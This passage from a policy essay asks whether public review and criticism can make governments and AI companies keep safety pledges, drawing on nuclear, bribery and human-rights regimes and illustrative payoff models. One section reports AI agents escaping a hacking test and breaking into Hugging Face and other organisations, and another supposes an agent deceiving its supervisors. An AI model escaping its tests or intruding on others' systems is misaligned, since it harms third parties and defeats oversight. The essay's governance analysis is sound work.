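These governments can keep information about their weapons secret. They also share a strong interest in preventing accidents, since a serious one in any country can turn voters everywhere against nuclear power. A government does not give its rivals an advantage by making its own reactors safer. Most delegates come from nuclear regulators, which can use foreign advice to argue for more money and authority at home.

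High attendance does not prove that the reviews work. Japan had been through four review meetings before the Fukushima disaster in March 2011. Throughout that time, its main nuclear regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, although the convention requires members to separate the two functions effectively. Japan did not create an independent regulator until 2012.

The convention's requirements have also stayed modest. After Fukushima, Switzerland proposed an amendment that would have pushed members to improve the safety of existing plants. The United States, Russia and others opposed it, and in 2015 the members settled for a non-binding declaration. The nuclear safety reviews are therefore better evidence that rivals will discuss a shared danger than that criticism can make them accept expensive new limits.

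### When exposure encourages cheating

In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argued that publicising a violation can weaken the rule that was broken. Many governments obey a security agreement only while they believe others are obeying it too. When they hear of a breach, they learn that cheating is more common than they thought. If the breach also threatens them, they may start cheating in self-defence.

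Invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose a secret weapons programme would cost a government 6 units, and that being unprepared for a rival with such weapons would cost it 20. Let *q* be the chance, in its leaders' estimate, that a rival is cheating. The government will hold back when

*q* × 20 < 6,

or when *q* is below 0.3. If its leaders put *q* at 0.1, the expected harm from holding back is 2 and they obey the ban. If a published report raises their estimate to 0.4, the expected harm is 8 and they start a programme. The report was accurate, and it may have embarrassed the original cheater, but there are now two violators instead of one.

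This gives well-informed governments a reason to keep quiet, even about a breach they dislike. In July 1969 Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, wrote to President Nixon that the United States might ideally want to stop Israel from possessing nuclear weapons, but that at a minimum it might want to keep Israel's possession of them from becoming an established international fact. One concern was that the Soviet Union might respond by helping Arab states to match Israel. Britain and the United States also confronted Soviet leaders in private about their biological weapons programme in 1990, long before discussing it openly. They had other reasons for discretion, including wanting to protect Mikhail Gorbachev and his reforms.

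Governments may also stay silent to protect their intelligence sources. Publishing a satellite image or an intercepted call may reveal how a government obtained it, and the violator can then hide better. In *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), Carnegie and Carson found that governments share more intelligence with international organisations that can keep it confidential, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Such an organisation could help detect breaches, but its members would have to give up some of the publicity on which reputational enforcement depends.

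Their argument about publicity applies more to some kinds of agreement than to others. If a government tortures its prisoners, its neighbours have no need to torture theirs in self-defence. Publicity could also strengthen a security agreement if governments already suspected one another of worse than the truth. In the example, leaders who put *q* at 0.5 would abandon their programme if credible inspections lowered it to 0.2. Keeping quiet about a violation is also risky, because the violator may expand its programme and a later leak may do more damage. The effect of exposure therefore depends on what governments believed beforehand, and on whether they can punish the violator or only copy it.

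### Great powers that gave way

Most of the great powers' responses described so far are discouraging. Britain closed the Al-Yamamah inquiry, the United States paused enforcement against foreign bribery, and neither China nor the United States followed the IMF's main advice. But great powers have sometimes made concessions when critics made them look bad in front of people whose support they wanted.

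During the Cold War, the Soviet Union told audiences in Asia and Africa about racial segregation in the United States. Governments usually find criticism from a rival easy to dismiss, but much of this criticism was true, and the United States was competing for the friendship of newly independent countries. In December 1952 the Justice Department urged the Supreme Court to rule against segregated schools in *Brown v. Board of Education*, warning in its brief that discrimination "furnishes grist for the Communist propaganda mills". The historian Mary Dudziak argues in *Cold War Civil Rights* (2000) that such concerns helped bring about reform but also limited it, because officials could be satisfied once the country's image had improved. Black Americans had been fighting segregation in the courts for decades, so foreign criticism added to an existing campaign.

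China shifted its policy slightly on Darfur, the region of Sudan where government forces and allied militias were killing civilians. China bought much of Sudan's oil and had shielded the Sudanese government at the UN. In 2007 campaigners began to call the 2008 Beijing Olympics the "Genocide Olympics". Within months China had appointed a special envoy, pressed Sudan to admit peacekeepers and voted for a joint UN and African Union force, but it kept buying Sudanese oil. China's leaders badly wanted the Olympics to go well, which gave critics influence that shrank after the Games.

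Of these cases, the French nuclear tests of 1995 come closest to a core security interest. President Jacques Chirac announced in June that France would carry out eight tests in the South Pacific. Governments around the Pacific protested, and consumers boycotted French wine. In August France backed a treaty banning every nuclear explosion, however small, and in January 1996 Chirac ended the series after six tests. The protests may have shortened the series and probably made France keener to support the treaty. But France had most of what it wanted by the time it stopped. The tests were meant to supply data for computer simulations that would replace testing, and French officials said six had been enough.

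## How public pressure on AI pledges has worked so far

AI companies made their first major pledges to a government in July 2023, so the record is shorter than those of the human rights and economic reviews. No international body regularly compares AI pledges with what companies and governments do. Researchers, campaigners, journalists and members of parliament have done most of the checking.

### What developers have promised

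| Pledge | Who made it | Main promises | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 15 companies, then Apple in 2024 | Test models, protect them from theft, report their limits | No official reviewer |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, 2024 | 16 companies at first, later 20 | Publish a safety framework, and stop if they cannot keep severe risks below its thresholds | No official reviewer |
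| Reports under the G7 Hiroshima Process, from 2025 | Any developer that volunteers | Answer a common questionnaire about safety practices | The OECD publishes the answers but does not verify them |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Six companies | Set up safety controls, internal checks, an outside audit and board oversight | An auditor that each company hires, and its own board |

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the first seven companies to join the 2023 commitments made promises only about models more powerful than the industry's current best. A company that trailed the leaders could keep releasing models that the commitments didn't cover. When eight more companies joined in September 2023, the White House extended the scope to any model more powerful than the company's own best.

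The Seoul commitments are closer to pledge and review, because each company sets its own risk thresholds, much as governments set their own climate targets. Companies promised to publish their frameworks by the Paris AI summit of February 2025. In December 2025 METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, listed such frameworks from 12 of the 20 companies that had made the promise. Some of the others may have published more general documents that METR did not count.

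The Hiroshima reports are the only ones that companies file with an international organisation. In September 2025 the OECD analysed the first 20 reports in *How Are AI Developers Managing Risks?* The filers included Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and a Korean preparatory school. The OECD found that tools for labelling AI-generated content were still rare outside some large companies. But it did not grade the answers, and developers with poor practices could choose not to file.

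### How companies score

Wang and colleagues split the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company runs a programme to detect insider threats. For each of the 16 companies, they looked for evidence in material the company itself had published by the end of 2024. A company scored 1 on a question if they found enough evidence and 0 otherwise.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came top with 83 per cent, or 25 of the 30 questions. Apple, which had joined only five months before the cut-off date, came last with 13 per cent, or 4 questions.

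Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves and that a thief would need in order to copy it. The average score was 17 per cent, or about 8 of the 48 possible points across three questions and 16 companies. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned any points.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. Some of the companies that scored zero on security build few models of their own. The study is therefore a better measure of what companies disclose than of what they do. It also cannot show whether the pledges changed anything. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report within six months on what they did to meet each commitment,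 partly so that outsiders can judge this.

The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, publishes the AI Safety Index, which covers more than pledges. A panel of independent experts grades companies on subjects including risk assessment, current harms and governance, using public documents and a survey of the companies.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
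| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C− | C |
| xAI | D | D |
| Meta | D | D |
| Zhipu AI (later Z.ai) | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | D− |

In both editions, no company got better than a D for its plans to keep very advanced AI under control. OpenAI scored 83 per cent on its White House promises but only a C+ here, which suggests that the promises required less than the experts thought necessary. The improvement between the two editions is hard to interpret because the institute changed some of the questions and graders.

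The Foundation Model Transparency Index offers better evidence that scoring can influence companies. It scores developers on how much they disclose about their models, and the average rose from 37 out of 100 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024. Before the second edition, the researchers asked companies to submit reports, and the companies disclosed an average of about 17 previously unpublished items each. But the average score fell to about 40 in the December 2025 edition. Stricter questions and a different group of companies explain part of the fall, so the scores do not show exactly how much companies backtracked. Even so, being graded was not enough to keep the companies getting more open.

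### Google's late safety report

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a report on its safety tests. In early April a Google executive told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that documentation would follow. But Google had already opened the model to users of its free service. In mid-April Google published a short model card, a summary of the model's design and test results. A fuller version followed on 28 April, more than a month after the release.

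In late August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, organised the letter. Companies had promised in Seoul to be open about how they carried out their commitments, and to explain what part, if any, governments and other outsiders played in their risk assessments. The signatories asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public could use it, to set a timetable for safety reports and to name its outside testers.

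Google told *Time* magazine that it was keeping its commitments. It also named three outside testing firms and said it had shared the model with Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, only after releasing it. Google could deny a breach because the Seoul text does not define deployment or set a deadline for reports.

Google released its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025 with a safety report, and said it had given the British institute early access. This was much closer to what the letter had asked for, but the law had changed in the meantime. EU duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and Google had signed a code of practice that committed it to giving regulators a safety report by the time it released a model. In September, California passed a law requiring large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier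 model, starting in January 2026.

Google probably named its testers because of criticism, since it did so in reply to a journalist's questions about the letter. The next report could have been on time because of either criticism or the new laws. Pressure from customers is a less likely explanation, because Gemini continued to grow while the documents were missing.

The same problem arises with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and promised a revised version within three months. In May, the Midas Project, a watchdog, pointed out that xAI had missed the deadline. The revised version appeared in August, the month the EU duties began.

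### Anthropic's promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training more capable models if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place. It replaced that policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic published the new policy itself, so nobody had to expose this retreat. Critics objected, and the newsletter Transformer headlined its account "The end of voluntary pauses", but Anthropic did not restore the pledge. The most likely reason is competition. A company that pauses alone can lose customers, staff and investors to rivals that carry on, and Anthropic's critics could not impose a comparable loss.

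Anthropic also changed the promise before publicly reaching a point where it would have had to pause, so critics could more easily accuse it of weakening a pledge than of breaking one. Whether the change conflicted with the Seoul commitments is also debatable, since they let each company decide which risks are intolerable.

The new policy did commit Anthropic to publishing regular risk reports and a plan for improving safety. Outsiders may therefore learn more about the dangers of its models but have a weaker promise to hold the company to.

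### The agent incidents and the White House Accord

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. The agents escaped the test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. METR later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests.

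OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks. Anthropic stopped its external hacking tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, six months after it dropped its general promise to pause.

The incidents explain these pauses better than criticism of a broken pledge does. A company whose agents break into other people's computers may face lawsuits, angry customers and further break-ins, whatever it has promised. Publicity still mattered, because once Hugging Face had announced the attack, OpenAI could hardly have kept its role quiet.

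The incidents also led to a new pledge. On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose name uses Trump's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it asks companies to prevent their models from breaking into computer systems, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's had done that summer.

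Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Trump called the one-page Accord "morally binding", though it is not legally enforceable. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, although both companies had made the 2023 commitments. The Accord also raises the possibility that its measures could become law. Companies therefore had a reason to sign even if they did not fear criticism, since a voluntary standard might delay or influence legislation.

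Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Accord provides for an outside auditor but, according to Business Standard, names no common auditor or single testing method. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's board, so the public may never see the findings.

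The Accord became easier to check on 3 December, when officials met the six companies and set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of 2026. They also promised to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and said they would "aim" for a board committee to review their compliance by the same date. From January, a journalist can ask each company whom it hired, but it will be much harder to find out whether the auditor did a thorough job.

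### What governments have promised

Governments have mostly promised to cooperate on AI. At the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to a declaration that they would work together on the risks of frontier AI. The declaration set no limits on what any of them could build. Scholefield and colleagues observe that many international initiatives on AI also rely on voluntary commitments or broad principles.

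The next summits did not review whether governments had kept their word, and they lost some support. The United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration of the Paris summit in February 2025, which is a different document from the *Paris Declaration* of November 2026. The British government complained that the 2025 text lacked practical clarity and did not deal adequately with national security. In the opinion article *Is the Paris AI Declaration as vulnerable as the climate accord?*, Guiao calls the 2025 text "merely a statement of intent".

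The UN General Assembly created a wider forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in August 2025. It planned meetings in Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027, where governments and others could share experience. A panel of 40 scientists supplies the Dialogue with evidence on AI's risks and benefits, but neither body examines individual countries' conduct. The Assembly also excluded military uses of AI from both. Reviewing pledges would require a new mandate. The United States would probably resist one, since Trump says the country opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

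### The United States and China after Shenzhen

The most important pledges between governments are those the United States and China have made to each other. During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two countries agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives November as the date of the next exchange but no date for opening the channel. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report.

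VOA (2026), citing Reuters, reported that by mid-November the channel was still not working and officials relied mainly on direct contact between senior figures. Reporters could establish this because the promise was specific, but it had no deadline, so neither government had to admit that it was late.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The nearest Chinese equivalent is Xi's more general statement that the two countries should ensure AI always remains under human control, reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

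AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent describing two different pledges. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". An AI system that shot down an incoming missile without human involvement would break the first pledge but might comply with the second. A government accused of a breach could cite whichever version suited it.

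Reviewers would also need to know what happened inside a military command, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The two countries were more precise in November 2024, when Xi and President Joe Biden met in Lima and both published statements that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. That pledge is just as hard to verify, but at least both governments used the same wording.

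Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, although he had previously argued that regulation would help China win the AI race. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what the guardrails would contain or when negotiations would start.

It is hard to credit public criticism with any of this, because both governments had their own reasons to avoid an accident that might turn into a military crisis. They also continued to compete. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's remote access to advanced chips, and Chinese ministries objected. Bessent insisted that competition would not affect the military understanding. The two presidents plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could put the understanding in writing.

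## Which conditions for effective review hold for frontier AI

In the regimes described so far, review had most influence where outsiders could see a breach, reviewers and governments accepted the same standard, and the government controlled the conduct in question. It also helped if a group at home cared and could act, if the critics included partners the government valued, and if someone could add a material penalty. Governments were easier to influence when restraint did not give a rival an advantage. The eighth condition, speed, is likely to matter more for AI than it did for human rights or bribery.

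No regime met all eight conditions, and some conditions have better evidence than others. For example, several independent studies suggest that domestic pressure matters, while the evidence that valued partners matter comes largely from what governments accepted and much less from what they then did.

The verdicts below apply to December 2026. The middle power is a country such as France or Canada, whose developers trail the leading American and Chinese companies.

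| Condition | United States | China | Middle power that hosts developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can see breaches | Partly: they see public releases, but internal models only if the company agrees | Partly: they can test openly published models, but not internal ones | Partly, as in the United States |
| There is an agreed standard | No | No | Partly, where EU law applies |
| The government controls the conduct | Partly: it could legislate but relies on voluntary promises | Yes | Partly: developers can move work abroad |
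| A domestic group cares and can act | Yes, though it has not won a federal law | Hardly | Yes |
| Critics include valued partners | Partly, but they are reluctant | Hardly | Yes |
| Someone can add material costs | Partly: courts, customers and state governments | Partly, but rivals already impose many | Yes |
| Restraint does not help a rival | Only for cheap pledges | Only for cheap pledges | Mostly |
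| Review is fast enough | Only if each release triggers one | Only if each release triggers one | Only if each release triggers one |

### What outsiders can see

Anyone can notice that a company has released a model without a safety report, but it is much harder to learn what happens before a release. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR researchers worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to training data, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff. They concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. But Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, saying that the evidence could help competitors.

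The IMF accepts worries about markets as grounds for deletions, and Anthropic's concern about competitors may be just as legitimate, but readers cannot tell how loosely the company applied it.

Access also depends on the companies' goodwill. METR takes no money from AI companies, but a reviewer who needs an invitation to return still has a reason to soften criticism. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) also reports that Anthropic offered a job to one of the METR report's co-authors during the project. The researcher declined, and METR has since changed its rules so that anyone in that position would have to step aside.

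A pledge about releases also does not cover some of the most capable systems. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* says that METR's data included three internal Anthropic models that were better than any the public had seen. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing, so a promise to test models before release would not have prevented the attack.

### The missing standard

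Governments have not agreed on which models a pledge should cover. In the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, the computation threshold for placing a model under special rules ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference.

They have not agreed on what a good test result is either. Small changes to a prompt's wording can greatly alter a model's score, and Britain's AI Security Institute has said that tests cannot yet certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues also cite researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that answers biology questions well may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. A published score could therefore leave a government's critics unsure whether to be alarmed.

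Anthropic's own rules show how this affects a promise. According to Rodriguez, the company planned to have strict security and monitoring in place by the time AI helped it make two years of progress in one. In August it said it had not reached that point. METR had exceptional access but could not settle whether the stricter duties applied. Its best estimate for October was almost exactly twice the earlier pace, but its range ran from 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic had already crossed the line, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* by the newsletter writer thezvi.

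OpenAI found only a small increase in its own rate of progress on a similar measure, according to Mother Jones. The difference between the two companies' results may be real, or it may come from their methods. OpenAI has since suggested that the industry track "perplexity", which measures how well a model predicts text (thezvi, in *AI #197*). A shared measure would help, though a model that predicts text well is not necessarily dangerous.

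Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said the United States and China would discuss sharing ways to test advanced systems, VOA reported. An agreed testing method would help a later review more than another general promise of safety would.

### Who could make a government act

China's government has the firmest control over its developers. Since 2023 it has required companies to register chatbots before offering them to the public, although regulators mainly check what the chatbots may say. The US government could require tests by law but has so far preferred voluntary agreements. A middle power can regulate the developers on its territory, but a company that dislikes the rules may train its models elsewhere.

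Domestic critics are stronger where the government has less control. In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that people could lose control of superintelligent systems. Representative Yassamin Ansari shared it and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development, according to VOA. American critics can also sue companies and lobby state governments. In China, researchers can warn officials in private, but if officials ignore them, no opposition party or free press can take up their warnings.

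The partners whose opinion the United States values most have reasons not to criticize it. Days before the Shenzhen summit, nine of them, including Britain, Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates, joined it in a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. A government that relies on American technology may not want to denounce an American company's safety tests. China's foreign ministry responded to the declaration by objecting to closed, exclusive groupings, and would probably object to a review by the same countries. China might find it harder to dismiss criticism from developing countries that it wants as customers for its models.

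Chip restrictions would deter China from breaking an AI pledge only if it could avoid them by keeping the pledge. They are a possible source of material pressure because Chinese developers want processors that the United States and its partners control. But the United States already restricts these chips for strategic reasons and tightened the limits again on 16 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Unless the United States offered to relax some of the restrictions in return for compliance, China would face them whether or not it kept its pledge.

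Rivalry is the biggest difference between frontier AI and the regimes where review worked. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

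A promise to test and publish is much easier to keep than a promise to pause, because a company can keep developing its next model while outsiders test the current one. But it becomes much harder to keep if a test reveals a problem that takes months to fix.

### One pledge in three states

Suppose each government promises that developers on its territory will test every frontier model before release and publish the result. The deterrence condition from earlier was

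*p* × *r* × (*L* − *B*) > *G*,

where *B* is the support leaders gain by defying their critics. The figures below are invented, but their order follows the verdicts above. Exposure is likely everywhere because a missing report is easy to notice.

| Illustrative values | United States | China | Middle power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of exposure (*p*) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Chance that someone who matters reacts (*r*) | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
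| Loss minus support gained (*L* − *B*) | 25 | 15 | 30 |
| Expected loss | 9 | 2.7 | 16.2 |
| Gain from skipping the test on an ordinary release | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Gain when the test would delay a model in a close race | 40 | 40 | 15 |
| Result for an ordinary release | Keeps the pledge | Keeps the pledge | Keeps the pledge |
| Result in a close race | Breaks the pledge | Breaks the pledge | Keeps the pledge |

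With these numbers, review is enough to make all three states keep their promises for ordinary releases. In a close race, it fails in both great powers. Even if exposure and reaction were certain, the United States would lose only 25 by breaking its promise and would gain 40. The middle power keeps its promise by a narrow margin, and would break it if its one large developer threatened to leave the country.

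A government may also prefer a poor test to none. If a company publishes a superficial report, the chance of exposure might fall from 0.9 to 0.2. The expected American loss would then be 2, so the government would tolerate such reports if it gained 4 by doing so. The superficial safety report would serve the same purpose as a new law does in the ritualism of the human rights reviews.

Reciprocity could help more than louder criticism. If American leaders were confident that China was testing its models too, their gain from a breach might fall from 40 to 8, just under their expected loss of 9. China's gain might also fall to 8, but its expected loss is only 2.7, so China would still break the pledge. Once the Americans found out, their gain would return to 40. A pair of pledges would therefore be only as strong as the weaker one, and each government would need a way to check the other's tests.

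The pledge is also modest. A government could fully comply with it even if a company released a model that had done badly on every test.

### Thirteen doublings between reviews

METR measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Britain's AI Security Institute, using the length that models complete 80 per cent of the time, estimated in May 2026 that it doubled every 4.2 months. Anthropic put the figure at roughly four months in June. Countries undergo the Universal Periodic Review about every 54 months, so at four months per doubling,

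54 / 4 = 13.5.

Thirteen full doublings multiply task length by 2¹³, or 8,192. If models could do one-hour tasks at the first review, they would be able to do tasks of about four working years by the second.

This is not a forecast, but the doubling time has stood up to some checking. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do each task. The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every version, which would still leave between 12 and 15 doublings. The task lengths were less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

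Equal multiples of a time horizon do not always mean equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that AI systems had little more difficulty with 30-minute tasks than with 2-minute ones. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The full title of METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

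The technology writer Ramez Naam raises a more basic objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He says data from inside OpenAI and Google show that the tasks AI can handle are much shorter in real work than in tests, and that progress at an 80 per cent success rate has been much slower than the trend predicts.

But even OpenAI's data imply quick change at lower success rates. In March 2026 its agents completed without help 23 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. By October they completed 35 per cent of tasks lasting four to eight hours. Since they did better on tasks twice as long, the task length they could manage at a 23 per cent success rate had more than doubled in about seven months. A doubling every seven months would still mean more than seven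 doublings between reviews.

At the four-month rate, there would be three doublings between annual reviews like the IMF's, and six between reviews on the two-year climate cycle. Scholefield and colleagues cite a proposal to revise the computation thresholds as often as every couple of months, so a review that took a year to prepare might apply outdated rules. A review that begins whenever a company is about to release a new model avoids most of this problem.

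### Whether review would discourage disclosure

Just as governments under review created fewer truth commissions, AI companies might stop recording or reporting incidents if reviewers used the reports against them.

Suppose that reporting an incident does a company 5 units of harm through bad publicity, and that being caught hiding it would do 20. The company does better to report when the chance of discovery is above 5/20, or 25 per cent. If reviewers then begin ranking companies by how many incidents they report, and this raises the harm from reporting to 12, the company will stay silent unless the chance of discovery is above 60 per cent.

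Incidents are most likely to go unreported when they harm nobody outside the company. Hugging Face, as the victim, could disclose the July attack, but if an agent deceives its supervisors on an AI company's own computers, there is no outside victim to report it. Governments have a further reason to stay silent, because telling a rival about an incident may reveal what a new model can do.

Confidential reporting, which aviation already uses, is a partial remedy. American pilots can report their own mistakes to a programme run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations reported within ten days. Companies in an AI agreement could similarly send incident reports to a separate office, which would remove identifying details and publish the lessons. Reviewers would then criticise companies for late or missing reports but not for the number they filed.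 However, the public would learn less about which company was at fault.

### How to design a review for AI

Governments that would never admit foreign inspectors might accept peer review, and they could start it within months. Peer review could restrain governments in the many cases where breaking a promise gains them little, and give campaigners, judges and legislators findings to cite. It would also produce agreed tests and experienced reviewers, which any stricter agreement would need.

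To get these benefits, governments should promise specific acts with dates. A promise of transparency leaves far more room for argument than a promise to publish the results of specified tests, and name the testers, before anyone outside the company can use the model. A separate clause should cover powerful models that a company uses only internally.

The reviewers should be specialists with a right of access written into the agreement. Companies will still need to keep some secrets, so a second body, such as a national AI institute, could read the redacted passages and say publicly whether the redactions were justified. Reviewers should also have to wait before taking a job with a company they have examined. As in the OECD's bribery reviews, the state under review should be able to record its objections but not block the report.

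Membership is harder to decide. Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, note that small groups such as the G7 can often move faster because their members already agree on much. A group of middle powers could begin without waiting for the United States or China, and its members would be criticising partners whose opinion they value. But it would leave out the two governments that matter most. Reciprocal pledges could give both a reason to join later, if each had to carry out its part only when the other did.

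Finally, someone outside the review should have a reason to act on its findings. Governments could refuse to buy models whose developers had not published their tests, and insurers could charge those developers more. Governments could also agree on penalties in advance. This would go beyond reputational enforcement, but the bribery reviews also seem to have achieved most when backed by the threat of prosecution.

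### The case for verification and penalties

Advocates of stricter agreements can accept all of this and still think it inadequate. Persuading most governments to free a few more prisoners is a success, even if others refuse. With AI, one breach could be catastrophic. Suppose companies release 20 important models a year, and each has a 5 per cent chance of a serious breach that review fails to deter. The chance of at least one such breach in a year is

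1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². By their figures, training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations as the ban would allow. They argue that checking is feasible because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips that come from a concentrated supply chain. The coalition would find existing chips, track new ones and monitor their use. It could punish violators with sanctions and visa bans, and disrupt their projects if that failed.

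Monitoring would help meet the deterrence condition by raising the chance of exposure, and penalties agreed in advance would make a reaction more likely and more severe. With *p* and *r* both at 0.9 and a net loss of 60, the expected loss would be 48.6, more than even the gain of 40 in a close race. Monitoring would also reassure each side that the other was holding back, which would reduce the gain.

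That reassurance can matter even without penalties. The 1987 American-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles let each side inspect sites on the other's territory but set no fines or sanctions. The remedy for cheating was to withdraw, as the United States did in 2019 after accusing Russia of a violation.

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist. They also acknowledge that inspections could leak sensitive information and that better algorithms could let developers do more with less computation. Limits on research would be harder to check than limits on chips, because checking them would depend on interviews and whistleblowers. Penalties would also work better against other countries than against the United States and China, which would lead the coalition. If either cheated, the other's main sanction would probably be to resume its own development.

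Scher and colleagues warn that the longer governments wait, the more likely it is that chips will spread and supply chains will become harder to control. If governments began with review and spent ten years building trust before adding verification, monitoring chips might no longer work by then.
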